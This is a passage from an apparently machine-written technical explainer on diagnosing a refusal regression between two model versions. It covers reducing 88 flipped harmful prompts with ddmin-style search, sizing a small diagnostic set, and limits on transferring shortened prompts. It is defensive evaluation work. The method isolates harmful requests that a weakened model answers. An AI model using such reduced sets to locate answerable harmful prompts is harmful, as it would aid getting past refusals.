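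With these precautions, a reduction that takes 18 calls on one model could take about 70, because each prompt is run on two versions and every response is generated twice. Reducing all 88 negative flips would take more than 6,000 calls.

### Start with the set of prompts

The company should reduce the set of prompts before it shortens any single one. Dropping whole prompts leaves the others unchanged, so the remaining harmful requests stay harmful. This step also doesn't need ddmin, because the model receives each prompt in a separate conversation. The prompts can't affect one another, so the company can pick out those whose labels changed. Only parts that can interact, such as the words within a prompt, need a search.

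Software engineers also work from large units to small ones. *HDD* (Misherghi and Su, 2006) applies ddmin first to the top level of a program, such as whole functions, and then to the statements inside whatever is left. This removes large irrelevant pieces early and keeps the program valid. The blog post on undefined behaviour describes a reduction that started with 128 files and ran for days. A reader suggested first using bisection to find the one file that mattered, which would take seven steps, and then reducing only that file.

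For the company, the work might go like this:

1. Give the 88 flipped prompts to both versions five more times, which takes 880 responses.
2. Keep the prompts that version 5 refuses at least four times out of five and version 6 answers at least four times out of five. Suppose 60 are left.
3. Sort them by topic, format and language, and compare each group's share with its share of the 360 prompts that version 5 originally refused.
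4. Choose about 20 that cover the main groups, and measure both versions on them again with new responses.

The repeats in step 1 remove prompts that flipped by chance. Step 3 may be the most informative. If 45 of the 60 prompts (75%) ask for a numbered list, compared with 120 of the 360 (33%), the list format deserves a closer look. The new measurement in step 4 corrects for choosing the prompts by their results.

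A set of 20 prompts can make later searches much quicker. Suppose version 5 refuses 95% of these prompts and version 6 refuses 10%. If we count a version as failing when it refuses ten or fewer, the chance of misjudging either one is less than one in a million, assuming the responses are independent. Testing each of 32 layers would take 640 responses instead of the 12,800 needed with the full set, and bisecting 500 checkpoints would take 180 instead of 3,600. This helps most when people label the responses, and hardly at all when each version needs hours of training first.

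However, the small set detects only the kind of failure used to build it. Suppose the 20 prompts mostly ask for numbered lists, and a new round of fine-tuning weakens refusals of medical requests in ordinary prose. The new model could refuse all 20 and still be much worse. Because the company chose the prompts to separate versions 5 and 6, the set is useful only for narrower questions, such as which layers are responsible or whether a repair has worked, and not for finding which stage caused the original loss.

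Two studies of shortened benchmarks support drawing the 20 prompts from several topics and adding some at random, although both measured general ability, not refusals. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted models' full scores accurately from 5% of the questions, but they used results from 30 other models to choose the questions. Their method did poorly with very few models, and the company has only two versions. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small subsets chosen from a whole benchmark worked almost as well for comparing models on new questions as on the original ones. Subsets chosen from a single subtask did slightly worse.

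Shortened prompts may not carry over to other models either. Alfageeh and colleagues shortened the same worked examples separately for six models, then tried each shortened version on the other five. With sampling turned off, the version shortened for Gemma 2 9B worked on all five, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. The one shortened for Qwen2.5 32B worked on none. The shortest versions generally transferred worst. To compare the student with its teacher, the company should use the original wording.

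The company should run the full refusal test, including the harmless prompts, before it releases a repaired model, regardless of the results on the small set. If the model still fails, the company can collect the remaining flips and reduce them again, as Zeller recommends fixing one cause of a crash before looking for the next. It should also restrict access to the reduced prompts while the faulty version is in use, because they are a short list of harmful requests that the system answers.
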